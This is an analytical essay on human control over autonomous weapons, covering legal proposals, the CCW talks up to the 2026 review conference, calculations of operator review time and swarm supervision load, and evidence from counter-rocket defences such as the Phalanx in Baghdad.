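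Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a lawyer and a philosopher of science, try to keep the strict rule as a default while allowing exceptions. They start from a scale by the computer scientist Noel Sharkey. At the highest level, a person deliberates about a target before starting any attack. At the next level down, software proposes a list of targets and a person chooses from it. The three lowest levels match the three arrangements in the shopping street. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that the right level varies with the weapon and the setting, but that at any level the human must be able to prevent a malfunction from becoming an indiscriminate attack, carry legal responsibility, and ensure that a moral agent makes decisions about people's lives. In their proposal, the higher levels apply unless states have agreed internationally on a particular exception, because nobody can be sure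 how such weapons will behave.

An agreed exception for defence against incoming projectiles would let the turret shoot down the missile under supervision, but the turret would need a further exception to fire at the window by itself. iPRAW, an international panel of researchers on the regulation of autonomous weapons, drew almost the same line in a statement to the United Nations talks, between a system that fires at incoming munitions and one that fires back at their source. The two systems may use the same gun and software. iPRAW argued that design and continued supervision could provide human control over interception, but that a counterattack requires an understanding of the situation at the source and a legal judgement before anyone uses force.

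This seems the most sensible answer to the avenue case, but states have not agreed on a list of exceptions, so for now the default would forbid even interceptions that navies have automated for decades. An exception for "incoming projectiles" would cover both the open sea and the avenue, even though a turret's stray rounds would fall into water at sea but could hit people queuing for a bus on the avenue.

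Other writers think that the last two seconds before a weapon fires get too much attention. Larry Lewis of CNA, an American research organisation that works for the US Navy and other agencies, reviewed past American operations in *Redefining Human Control* (2018). People had decided to fire and still killed civilians or friendly troops, often because of an earlier error, such as a mistaken identification. Lewis concluded that human control should cover the whole targeting process, from planning to the strike. His evidence gives good reason to doubt that a person at the trigger is enough, but weaker reason to remove that person, because incident reports mostly cover cases where the last check failed, and less often those where operators looked again and held their fire.

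Vincent Boulanin and colleagues sorted the earlier measures into three groups in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), a joint report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC. Some measures limit the weapon's types of target and its area and duration of use, or make it fail safely. Others change the environment, for example by keeping civilians out with barriers or warnings. The rest concern the people who supervise the weapon and can switch it off.

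On the avenue, engineers could restrict the turret to small, very fast objects on course for the vehicle, and use ammunition that destroys itself in the air. The patrol could drive at four in the morning, and the crew could leave the turret off until they reach a stretch where they expect an ambush. These measures may give people a good deal of control over the interception, even though nobody approves it. But a force can seldom change the environment in a busy city, and supervision is nearly useless within two seconds, so control depends almost entirely on the limits built into the weapon. No such limit makes it acceptable to fire at the window the missile came from, because the turret can't identify who is in the next room, even if it locates the launch point exactly.

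The Australian philosopher Kate Devitt proposes the boldest form of control in advance, which she calls "meaningful human command". She borrows from medicine, where patients write advance care directives in case they become unable to speak for themselves. A commander could similarly write an advance control directive before an operation, stating what a weapon may do in situations too fast, or too slow and tedious, for a person to follow. Officers could debate the draft without the time pressure of an attack, and the signed directive would record who accepted which risk, which a hurried button press would not.

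The medical comparison is weaker in a city street because a patient accepts risks to her own body, while a commander accepts them for strangers in a third-floor flat. Doctors and relatives can also see when a directive doesn't fit the case, whereas the turret will apply its directive as written. A commander could reasonably authorise return fire along an avenue that the army had found empty an hour before. On an occupied avenue, the directive would have to permit shooting into rooms its author knows nothing about, and having written it calmly would not make up for that.

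Russia's government rejects any separate standard for human control. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, which the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcribes, its delegate called human control an important means of complying with IHL, but said that states should choose its forms and methods. He saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions and claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. A lawyer sympathetic to this position could add that existing law already addresses the problem. Distinction, proportionality and precautions apply at any speed, so if no one can assess the risk to the neighbours before the turret fires, the attack may be unlawful even without a separate requirement for meaningful human control.

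Another competent lawyer could reach the opposite view. A soldier with a machine gun who saw a missile leave that window might lawfully fire at the window within two seconds, and he wouldn't know who was in the next room either. The lawyer would argue that if the soldier may fire, the turret may too. One answer is that the soldier can still react to a child at the neighbouring window, and that his mistake is limited to him, while an error in the turret's software is repeated on every vehicle that carries it. IHL doesn't specify how much weight these differences deserve. Supporters of new rules want states to agree on this before each army decides for itself.

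### From talks to a draft

States have discussed human control over autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2013, when members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to hold expert meetings, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The 1980 convention has separate protocols for weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a few governments can block what all the others want.

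At the review conference of December 2021, Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for preventing negotiations on binding rules, which 40 countries were calling for at the time, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). An American proposal for a voluntary code of conduct also got little support. The conference agreed only to ten days of talks in 2022, if funding allowed.

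In 2023 the parties gave their expert group the more definite task of formulating the elements of an instrument by consensus, without prejudging whether it would be binding. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, held 30 days of formal meetings over three years and kept revising a "rolling text". The draft used "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead of Article 36's phrase, "meaningful human control". Speaking for Article 36, Elizabeth Minor (2024) told the group in *No reason to delay negotiations* that the text still summed up well the obligations needed to preserve meaningful human control.

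Agreement on the phrase did not settle when people had to exercise control. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that In den Bosch asked delegations in 2025 whether people always had to exercise it while the weapon was selecting and engaging targets, or could sometimes do so indirectly beforehand.

Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* says that the draft definition at the September 2025 session covered weapons that can "select and engage" a target without human intervention, and that delegations argued over whether to add "identify". The word had been added by December. Each extra verb gives a government another way to claim that its weapon falls outside the definition. For example, if an operator has marked twenty vehicles as hostile and the software picks which to destroy, it is unclear whether the weapon has identified anything. At the September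 session, the 42 states behind the joint statement that Australia did not join said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its version of 18 December, calls human judgement and control necessary to keep the use and effects of these weapons within international law. It says states "should" secure this control in several ways. A human in a responsible chain of command assesses the legal obligations, with due regard for ethics. Commanders limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. The weapon must not significantly change its own mission parameters, for instance by learning during the operation, and people must be able to deactivate it in time, or it must be able to disable itself. States should also keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and restrict its use to "military objects".

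Most of these measures take effect before launch. A turret with an off switch that may fire only at missiles, along one avenue, for one hour, could meet the draft's requirements without anyone approving any of its shots. The last item would probably have kept it from firing at the window.

### What the adopted report changed

The experts adopted their final report, which UNODA, the UN disarmament office, lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, on Friday 4 September 2026. (They had stopped the clock, and in fact finished in the early hours of Saturday.) Human Rights Watch (2026) welcomed its statement that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, but called the text significantly watered down, and blamed "certain states, including Russia and the United States". Set against the December draft, the changes that bear on human control are these:

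| | December 2025 draft | Adopted report, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The standard | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement", as the chair and Turkey describe it |
| The law it serves | International law, in particular IHL | IHL only, on Human Rights Watch's reading |
| Ethics | Due regard for ethical considerations | Reference removed |
| Targets | Use restricted to "military objects" | Restriction already missing from the July 2026 draft |
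| Design and development | Must take the rules into account | References removed |

The new word order may matter. Human Rights Watch's statement during the last session, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), had asked the group to attach "human" to both "judgement" and "control". If "human" now applies only to "judgement", a government could argue that software limits supply the control and that a person supplies the judgement once, at launch. The chair's summary of the law was slightly broader than the campaigners' reading, since he spoke of international law applicable in armed conflict.

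For cities, the loss of the restriction on targets weakens the text most. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked states to restore it in a clearer form, limiting targets to military objectives by nature, and to ban autonomous weapons that target people. Either rule would have prohibited the turret from firing on the gunner by itself. The paper still considered the July draft a strong enough basis for negotiations.

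Human Rights Watch also regretted the removal of the terms predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. They appear in the July draft but not in the December draft or the final report, so on this point the final report is weaker than the July draft but not obviously weaker than the December one. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) transcript for 3 September, the chair admitted that some delegations thought the terms had no agreed meaning in IHL, and he tried to keep them by adding explanations.

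In den Bosch also made a smaller edit to the first of the four conditions, understanding the weapon. Under the December wording, states were to ensure that commanders and operators understood its capabilities, limitations and likely effects. He thought this too hard to guarantee, so he changed the text to require only that states ensure these things *can* be understood. An officer who never read the manual would be a problem under the December wording but perhaps not under the later one.

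Before the adoption, however, the chair clarified for the record that the definition depends on what a weapon can do, whatever its designers intended. According to the United Nations transcript, he added that a "specific group of targets" means a group that the people responsible for the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. A weapon that picks its own targets within a category still falls under the definition. Directive 3000.09 makes nearly the same distinction.

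Turkey's delegate then said that the text's references to control and human judgement set no standard beyond existing IHL and should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" over a weapon at every phase of its use. Turkey also read the text as allowing weapons to perform autonomous functions, including for self-protection, within mission parameters that a person has authorised. The delegate noted that Turkey isn't a party to Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that sets out many of the rules on attacks, and opposed using the report as the basis for a binding instrument.

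One government's statement doesn't bind the others, but Turkey is probably right on the central point. Even the December draft, which campaigners preferred, let states exercise control through limits set beforehand, without requiring a person's constant attention. The self-protection clause is more worrying because it could cover both the interception and the shot at the window.

### The review conference

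By the time the expert group finished, 76 states supported negotiations on a binding instrument. Human Rights Watch counted 70 of them as parties to the convention, a small majority of the parties. At the preparatory meeting a week later, Austria argued that another mandate only for discussion would solve nothing. China wanted a mandate acceptable to everyone, and Britain wanted one with broad support. Russia hoped for a new expert group that would remain a forum for discussion.

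The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ended early on Saturday 21 November, after overnight talks. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots wanted the negotiations to take one year. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian report that relays The Guardian, states that more than 100 states favoured a treaty. Ukraine, which has more recent experience of drone warfare than most, was among those it lists as supporting a protocol or being open to one. It adds that Russia drew out the proceedings to block stricter limits and that the United States did not support binding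 rules either.

The parties agreed that the expert group would spend two years elaborating an instrument. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The mandate leaves the instrument's legal nature open, and Anews reports that the group may recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. The group now has an agreed text to start from and an instrument to write, which is more than the 2021 conference produced. Any binding outcome still depends on consensus in 2028.

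Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the secretary-general had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The ICRC said it "regrets" that states failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one. It noted that in October, 163 states in the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee, had supported a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate".

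States that lose patience can negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as others did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. No single government could veto such a treaty. However, it would bind only the states that joined, and the United States and Russia probably would not, so it would probably not bind an American or Russian officer who has to decide about the turret.

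## Working out how much time a human has to review an attack

Whichever policy applies, a person can use judgement during an attack only if there is time for it. An officer can estimate this before the operation by comparing the time available with the review time. The time available runs from the alert to the last moment at which a decision can still change the outcome. The review time is how long a person needs to look, think and answer. If the review time is longer than the time available, a weapon that needs approval will fire too late or not at all, and a supervisor's veto over an autonomous weapon will not come in time to stop the attack.

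### Distance, speed and delays

A drone carrying explosives flies towards a checkpoint at 20 metres a second. The checkpoint is near a bend in a street, so its camera first detects the drone 150 metres away, 7.5 seconds before it arrives. On open ground, the camera might detect it 2 kilometres away, 100 seconds before it arrives.

The operator who has to approve the shot has less time than that. A force would have to measure its own delays, but these are plausible figures. The software tracks the drone for one second before it raises the alert. The picture takes half a second to reach the operator, the answer takes half a second to reach the gun, and the gun takes another second to aim and hit. The gun must also hit the drone at least 30 metres from the checkpoint, or the explosion will injure people there, and the drone covers those 30 metres in 1.5 seconds. That adds up to 4.5 seconds,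 leaving the operator 3 seconds in the street and 95.5 seconds in the open. The drone is in view about 13 times as long in the open, but the operator has nearly 32 times as long to decide, because the delays are the same in both places.

The same calculation can show how far away the drone must be when the operator first sees it. An operator who needs 12 seconds must see it at 330 metres, since 12 seconds of review and 4.5 of delay make 16.5 seconds of flight. Better electronics can't provide enough review time in the street, because even with no delays the drone would reach the 30-metre line in 6 seconds. A second camera beyond the bend might solve the problem.

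These figures slightly overstate the review time in open ground. At 2 kilometres a small drone is a speck, and the operator may know that something is coming long before the picture shows whether it carries a bomb or a parcel. Review time should start when the operator could first tell the difference.

A supervisor also has less time to review anything that changes after the attack is announced. The drone over the shopping street announces its attack ten seconds ahead, and a half-second delay each way leaves the supervisor nine seconds to review it. If two customers turn towards the pharmacy seven seconds into the count, the supervisor sees them at 7.5 seconds and must cancel by 9.5, which leaves two seconds to notice them and press the button.

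Review time is harder to estimate than flight time because it varies from case to case. An empty road may take four seconds to check and a crowded one forty. Many reviews will take longer than the average, so it's safer to plan around the time within which trained operators finish, say, 95 out of 100 reviews, and to measure it with tired operators and cluttered images.

### One reviewer, many weapons

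So far the operator has had only one attack to review. But much of the appeal of autonomous weapons is that one person can send out many of them, and that person must then divide their attention among the requests for review.

Robotics researchers use a measure called fan-out to estimate how many robots one person can handle. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) defines it using two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable minimum, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to deal with the robot.

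Fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

The division gives the number of other robots the operator can attend to while one robot runs by itself, and adding one counts that robot. If each vehicle needs a review every five minutes and a review takes 12 seconds, the formula gives 300 ÷ 12 + 1, or 26 vehicles, so one operator could seemingly handle 20 comfortably.

A queue gives a much less comfortable answer. With twenty vehicles, a request arrives every 15 seconds on average and takes 12 seconds to review, so the operator is busy 80 percent of the time. The simplest queueing model assumes that requests arrive at random and that review times follow an exponential distribution, which means many short reviews and a few very long ones. In that model the average response time, including the review itself, is one divided by the difference between the rate at which the operator can review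 requests and the rate at which they arrive:

1 ÷ (1/12 − 1/15) = 60 seconds

The chance that a response takes longer than 30 seconds is e^(−30/60), or 61 percent. The same model gives these results for other arrangements:

| Vehicles | Reviewers | Share of time each reviewer is busy | Average response | Responses later than 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 40% | 20 seconds | 22% |
| 20 | 1 | 80% | 60 seconds | 61% |
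| 24 | 1 | 96% | 5 minutes | 90% |
| 26 | 1 | Over 100% of capacity | Grows without limit | Eventually nearly all |
| 20 | 2, sharing one list | 40% | 14 seconds | 12% |

The average response time rises slowly at first and then very steeply as one reviewer takes on more vehicles. It is 20 seconds with ten vehicles, a minute with twenty and five minutes with twenty-four. Adding a second reviewer who takes requests from the same list cuts the average for twenty vehicles to 14 seconds. If each reviewer had ten vehicles of their own, the average would be 20 seconds, because one could sit idle while the other had a backlog.

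The effect of a late answer depends on whether the operator must approve each attack or can only veto it. Suppose twenty drones have targets that stay in view for 30 seconds. If each drone needs approval, 61 percent of the requests lapse and the force loses those chances to attack. If each drone strikes after 30 seconds unless someone cancels, the same 61 percent go ahead before the operator has finished reviewing them. So if a commander switches from approval to veto because the operator can't keep up, attacks that would have lapsed will go ahead without a completed review.

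### Why the two formulas disagree

Fan-out is the number of vehicles one operator can handle, while the queue determines how long each request waits for review. The figure of 26 assumes that each review lasts exactly 12 seconds and that the next request arrives just as the last review ends. The operator then returns to the first vehicle after 312 seconds, with no idle time and no vehicle left waiting. With 20 vehicles the operator has some idle time, but when requests arrive at random, some come close together and have to wait.

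A reviewer's average workload can be low even when several alerts arrive at once and some have to wait. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on training robot arms, estimates from tests of a single robot that one person helping ten robots would be busy between 8.5 and 30.8 percent of the time, depending on the task. It cautions that such averages "do not bound simultaneous alerts or waiting times".

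The simple queue overstates delays in other ways. If every review took exactly 12 seconds, the average response for twenty vehicles would fall from 60 seconds to 36. In the model, requests also keep arriving at the same rate while earlier ones wait. If each vehicle instead sent no new requests while waiting, and its next five minutes began only after it received an answer, the average would fall to about 33 seconds with the original mix of short and long reviews. Fan-out also assumes that vehicles wait in this way, and with 26 of them the average response would still be about 55 seconds.

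The queue model is too optimistic for a city because it assumes that requests arrive independently, when a single event can trigger several. If a convoy turns into an avenue watched by five drones, for example, five requests arrive at once. At 12 seconds each, the operator needs a minute to answer them all. By then, the convoy may have left the place shown in the operator's image.

Neither formula measures the quality of a review. An operator who halves the interaction time by glancing at each picture for only six seconds raises the fan-out from 26 to 51 and nearly eliminates the queue. (The section on supervision covers why people drift into approving whatever a machine proposes.) Neglect time has a similar weakness, because it depends on what is happening on the ground. It may be five minutes for a drone searching an empty warehouse district, but could drop to seconds when a school lets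 out below. Anyone who quotes a fan-out for armed drones ought to state what minimum performance they assumed and whether it took account of the people on the ground.

### What the OFFSET trials measured

The best-known field evidence comes from OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). Two teams of contractors operated swarms of small drones and wheeled robots in mock towns where the US military trains for urban combat. The last of six field exercises took place at Fort Campbell in November 2021.

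*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can. The commander sat in a room with no view of the swarm and wore a virtual reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the town with the vehicles marked on it. Two people took turns as commander, and the team collected data in twelve shifts, four of which used only simulated vehicles because rain had forced the team indoors. On the main days at the site, the swarm had roughly 80 to 90 physical vehicles and 30 or more simulated ones. The largest swarm had 140 physical and 50 simulated vehicles, but two commanders ran it together.

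Every five seconds, software estimated the commander's workload from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (about 3 percent) were in the overload range. The share rose to 16 percent during an intense 35-minute period on the day distinguished visitors came, when the team launched 74 different vehicles.

Even three percent can matter, because overload comes in spells. The longest lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, while the team struggled with a failing network. If a request came every 15 seconds, 17 would arrive in that time.

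The commanders coped because they rarely dealt with individual vehicles. They chose a tactic, such as surveying a building, and software picked suitable vehicles nearby and planned their routes. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams compares this to a quarterback calling a play. When the commanders had to pick vehicles by hand, the work became tedious and error-prone, and one of them felt "red lined". The other OFFSET team, from Northrop Grumman, also used high-level commands, and one user controlled 174 vehicles at the final exercise.

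Group orders help less with reviewing attacks. Taranta and colleagues explain that an operator's effort grows in proportion to the number of robots when each needs separate instructions. Group orders avoid this, because "survey that building" is one order whether it sends three drones or thirty. But if thirty drones find thirty targets in thirty streets, somebody has to check the surroundings of each target. The OFFSET ratios are therefore weak evidence of how many individual attacks one person could review.

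The trials did not test such reviews either. Printed square tags, similar to barcodes, stood in for enemies, explosive devices and civilians, and a drone identified each tag by reading its number. "Neutralising" an enemy meant exchanging a Bluetooth signal with the tag. Commanders never had to judge from a blurred image whether someone was armed. The team had tried live video at earlier exercises and found it of little use outdoors because the pictures were poor, bandwidth was limited and vehicles repeatedly lost contact. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that real image recognition, with its false identifications, might raise the commander's workload, and that even a few live feeds probably would.

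The two commanders were also unusual because both had helped develop the system and had worked on the project for four years. Other people changed batteries, watched for accidents and relayed messages. The workload figures are rough. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the team used a model to estimate the visual part of the workload, and supervising a swarm on a display depends heavily on sight.

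One finding, about late position reports, does apply directly to the time calculation. The vehicles needed a clear line of sight to a base station, and buildings often blocked it. During one bad spell the reports arrived at least half a minute late, but the team kept giving orders. "We were flying blind," one commander said. For the checkpoint, a picture half a minute old would show an empty street until well after the drone had hit.

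### Smaller experiments since then

Two experiments published in 2026 come closer to measuring how much a supervisor notices. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) had six professional pilots supervise up to 15 simulated drones inspecting city buildings. The pilots worked with a miniature three-dimensional city much like the one in OFFSET, and could take manual control of one drone while the others carried on. As the fleet grew, the researchers tested what the pilots knew about the mission and its dangers. The pilots kept a good grasp of events with 5 to 10 drones, but with more they stopped following the fleet as a whole and reacted to alerts.

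The pilots' change of habit may matter more than the number, which comes from only six people and a task without weapons. A supervisor who waits for alerts will catch only what the software flags. If it flags low batteries and likely collisions but not pedestrians, the supervisor will miss the pedestrians.

In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 volunteers seven-second clips of 4 to 24 coloured drones flying across a map. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and the volunteers had to name its colour and rate their own workload. Adding or removing two drones between clips made little difference to accuracy. Accuracy fell below its steady-size level when the number of drones rose by eight, and improved when the number dropped by eight. After small reductions, the volunteers still rated their workload as high, as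 though some strain had carried over.

Watching dots on a screen is very different from judging an attack, and Hunt and colleagues say that software could do most such monitoring while people handle new problems. The result is still useful in practice. If one of two supervisors leaves and the other takes over ten extra drones, the reviews in the next few minutes are likely to be worse than those of someone who had that many all along.

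Hunt and colleagues also note that fan-out has no universal value, because it changes with the task, the controls and the behaviour of the swarm. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that when Olsen and Wood tested simulated robots in a search task, the gains from adding robots tailed off after about eight. The figures of 8, 5 to 10 and 174 can all be correct, because the people in these studies were doing different jobs. The lower figures seem the better guide for decisions about attacks in a city, since the FleetScape pilots at least had to know what individual drones were doing. A force would still need to run its own trial with realistic targets and bystanders.

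### Does speed force delegation?

The time a human has to review an attack can be limited by an incoming weapon, a lost communications link, or the tempo a commander has chosen. Many people argue that modern combat is too fast for human approval, so armed forces will have to let machines decide, but they treat these three sources of time pressure as one.

Once a weapon is launched, the defenders cannot change how much time they have to respond. The missile on the avenue arrives three seconds after launch, and if no one can review a shot at it in that time, the choice is between automatic defence and none. (The next section covers which defensive shots are acceptable.) Before the launch, officers can influence that time by choosing another route or putting cameras further out. The three-second deadline may partly result from a decision to drive down that avenue at noon.

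When a radio link fails, the supervisor has no time to review the attack, even if the target is a parked vehicle that will stay there all afternoon. But losing the link doesn't make the attack urgent, so the drone can hold its fire or fly back to where the radio last worked. The military objection is that an enemy with a jammer could then stop every attack. That is a real drawback, which a commander might accept over a shopping street but not over an empty valley. In both places, the commander has to decide in advance what the drone should do without supervision, and can take as long as planning allows.

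All other time pressure comes from the pace the commander sets, including the length of a countdown, the number of targets a headquarters expects to strike in a day, and an order to fire as soon as the software finds a match. This pressure can be just as intense for the person at the screen, but a commander can easily relax it with a new order, for example by extending a countdown from ten seconds to sixty if ten are too few to check the pharmacy.

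Fleeting targets fall in between. If the troop carrier is about to drive off, the enemy sets the deadline, but a commander who misses it loses only a chance to attack, and can decide to give up that chance rather than strike without review. A carrier that is about to open fire on a patrol is more like the incoming missile. People can also misjudge which of these situations they face, and one purpose of the review is to find out.

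A scenario published by The Cove in 2026 shows how easily a deadline goes unquestioned. At 02:47 an Australian officer receives a target recommended by a coalition partner's AI. Intelligence staff have spent sixteen hours building a picture of life around the target. The officer has ninety seconds to authorise the strike, and the legal adviser has thirty of those seconds. The scenario gives no reason for the deadline. Ninety seconds may be all there is if the target is about to disappear, but if the limit only reflects the partner's preferred pace, the officer can ask for more time. The officer or the lawyer could also have joined the work during the sixteen hours, when there was plenty of time to ask where the information came from.

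The article suggests procedures that units could try. A second person would review AI-recommended strikes above a set level of risk, and the unit would decide in advance the longest delay this review may cause. The legal adviser would work through five questions. If the adviser has thirty seconds, that leaves six seconds to ask and answer each one. The last question is what the commander would want to know with ten more seconds. If there is a good answer, that is an excellent reason to wait, unless something outside headquarters really does limit the time available to strike.

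### Slowing down, and the military reply

Stewart and Hinds (2023), a military adviser and a legal adviser at the ICRC, argue in *Algorithms of war* that forces should often make these decisions more slowly, because with more time people see more, understand more and can develop more options. The paper is about software that supports human decisions, but its reasons apply at least as strongly to weapons that attack by themselves.

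Seeing more depends on what soldiers call a pattern of life, a record of who comes and goes around a possible target and when. This can't be sped up, because observing a day's activity takes a day. Stewart and Hinds recall the American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, which killed ten civilians during the evacuation. The responsible commander said afterwards that his forces had lacked "the luxury of time" to develop a pattern of life. Old footage is a poor substitute when circumstances have changed, as they had in Kabul, where the Taliban takeover and the evacuation had altered how people moved about.

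Understanding the place also takes time, and an officer who receives a finished recommendation has missed the work that would have taught them about it. Extra minutes may allow a warning, let another unit get into position, or give residents a chance to take shelter. They may also lead the commander to call off the attack.

Supporters of military AI argue that software can speed up the slow preparatory steps and leave people more time at the end. Stewart and Hinds think this oversimplifies targeting, because people need time to think throughout the process, not only before the final decision. They are right that saved time doesn't automatically go to the reviewer, but orders can require that it does. Their argument is therefore stronger against how forces tend to use the software's speed than against the software itself.

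Waiting also carries risks. In the shopping street, the officer who holds off while the pavement is empty may find it full half an hour later. Soldiers under fire can't watch a neighbourhood for a fortnight, and a long battle exposes civilians to more days of shelling and hunger. Stewart and Hinds themselves quote military doctrine that commanders should plan carefully when they have time and acting sooner brings no advantage. Most of the disagreement is about how often both conditions hold.

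Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) give a version of the military reply in *Meaningful Human Command*, a phrase Devitt also uses. They argue that control over each machine is too limiting a model because it assumes robots with little autonomy and an operator who manages every detail. As machines become more capable, they say, the human role should shift from control to command. They build on mission command, in which a commander states the aim, the limits and the acceptable risk, and trusts subordinates to make time-sensitive decisions themselves. The idea is attractive on a battlefield, where radio links are weak and delayed, because it doesn't depend on anyone answering within seconds.

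This is a sensible way to prepare for an incoming missile or a broken communications link. It is a weaker justification when the commander has chosen a fast tempo, because the commander could give the reviewer more time. The comparison with human subordinates is also uncertain, and Hepworth and colleagues mark several principles of mission command as only partly applicable to machines. A lieutenant who finds the street full of shoppers can guess that her colonel would want her to wait, but a drone would carry out its orders as written, like the turret under Devitt's directive.

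## Deciding which targets may be attacked without individual approval

A weapon that carries out its orders as written is safest with targets that its sensors can recognise and whose legal status will not change between launch and strike. A mortar bomb in flight meets both conditions, because radar can detect it and it is always a weapon. A camera can recognise a particular hotel just as easily, but the hotel's legal status depends on who is staying there. People are hard for sensors to recognise as targets, and their legal status can also change.

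### Incoming rockets and missiles

To stop a rocket, a radar has to find a small, fast object and calculate from its path where it will land. Once it has done so correctly, there is almost no legal doubt that the rocket may be attacked, because it is military by nature and has nobody aboard. The remaining doubt is about harm to the people underneath. The ICRC points out that the treaty definition of an attack covers violence "in offence or in defence", so the rules on civilian harm also apply to defensive fire over a town.

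In 2005 the American military began using the Phalanx, a ship's gun, on land in Iraq to shoot down rockets and mortar bombs aimed at its bases. *Army, Navy team up to protect Victory Base Complex* (Hiatt, 2010) reports that a crew in Baghdad had between 3 and 30 seconds to respond. Radars predicted the point of impact almost as soon as a rocket was launched, and soldiers in an engagement centre examined the track. If the airspace was clear and the object met known criteria, an officer called the battle captain gave the command to fire. *Iron Shield mission forges Army, Navy bond* (Alperin, 2009) and *C-RAM transforms defense tactics* (Kenney, 2012) also report that someone had to confirm the target before the gun fired.

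The gun could have fired without that person's approval. Its maker, Raytheon, listed "man-in-the-loop, autonomous or integrated operation" in slides from 2007. But the published accounts from Baghdad describe a gun that fired only with approval, so Baghdad is weaker evidence for autonomous weapons than it first appears.

Approval could be this quick because the battle captain had to know only that no aircraft was in the way and that the track looked like a rocket. Nobody could also check the streets beyond the fence in three seconds, so any protection for the people there had to come from earlier decisions about where to put the gun, which way it could point and what it would fire.

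The choice of ammunition matters a good deal. At sea, a Phalanx fires tungsten rounds that fall into the water if they miss. Raytheon's slides warn that this standard ammunition could be lethal, so the land version fires explosive rounds that destroy themselves. They burst on hitting the target or when the tracer burns out, according to Forces News' *Frightening Footage From Phalanx Battery Emerges*, which shows British guns in Basra. Some danger remains, since the gun fires hundreds of rounds at each target. If a burst contained 300 rounds and one in a hundred failed to explode, three live shells would land somewhere in the city. (That failure rate is hypothetical.)

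It is also unclear how much the guns achieved. In 2006 the Pentagon's test office judged in *Counter-Rocket, Artillery, Mortar (C-RAM)* that detection, warning and interception had been very effective in reducing casualties. But at the time seven bases had the warning system and only one had the gun, so much of the reduction may have come from the warnings.

Later reports from Baghdad's Green Zone, where the American embassy stands, are mixed. The guns fired at four or more rockets in January 2022, but Al-Monitor (2022) reported that three landed inside the embassy perimeter and another hit a school, injuring a woman and a girl. The guns also fired during an attack in November 2020, which killed a young girl and injured five civilians, according to a journalist's report reproduced in The War Zone's *Centurion’s Roaring Whips Of Exploding Shells Are Still Engaging Rockets*. The Times of Israel's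 *Rocket fired toward US embassy in Iraq injures child* describes another case, in which officials thought the embassy's gun might have tried to intercept the rocket. The reports attribute the casualties in all three cases to the rockets, and none establishes whether an interception changed where a rocket fell.

The cause of an injury is sometimes unclear. Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, collected conflicting reports of what caused injuries in Baghdad on 30 March 2026. An Iraqi security source blamed fragments of a downed drone, and a local outlet blamed projectiles from the American embassy's defences. A police official quoted by Basnews (2026) also blamed drone debris, but said that Iraqi air defences had intercepted the drone. The embassy's firing log might settle the matter. Falling debris is certainly dangerous. Xinhua's *BAHRAIN-IRANIAN ATTACK-INTERCEPTION-AFTERMATH* (2026) reports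 that pieces of intercepted drones slightly injured an 11-year-old girl in Bahrain and damaged houses.

An interception can move danger from the people inside a base to the people who live next to it. When the radar predicts that a rocket will land in an empty car park inside the base, the neighbours are safest if the gun does not fire.

Attack drones give defenders more time to decide, because many fly much more slowly than rockets. The embassy's gun shot down two of at least three drones in one attack in March 2026, according to a Reuters report relayed by JNS's *US embassy in Baghdad hit by Iranian drones*. A drone that flies at 50 metres a second and appears 3 kilometres away takes a minute to arrive. In that time, a person may be able to choose where along its path to shoot it down so that the debris does the least harm. A commander who lets the gun fire by itself at rockets therefore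 need not do the same for drones.

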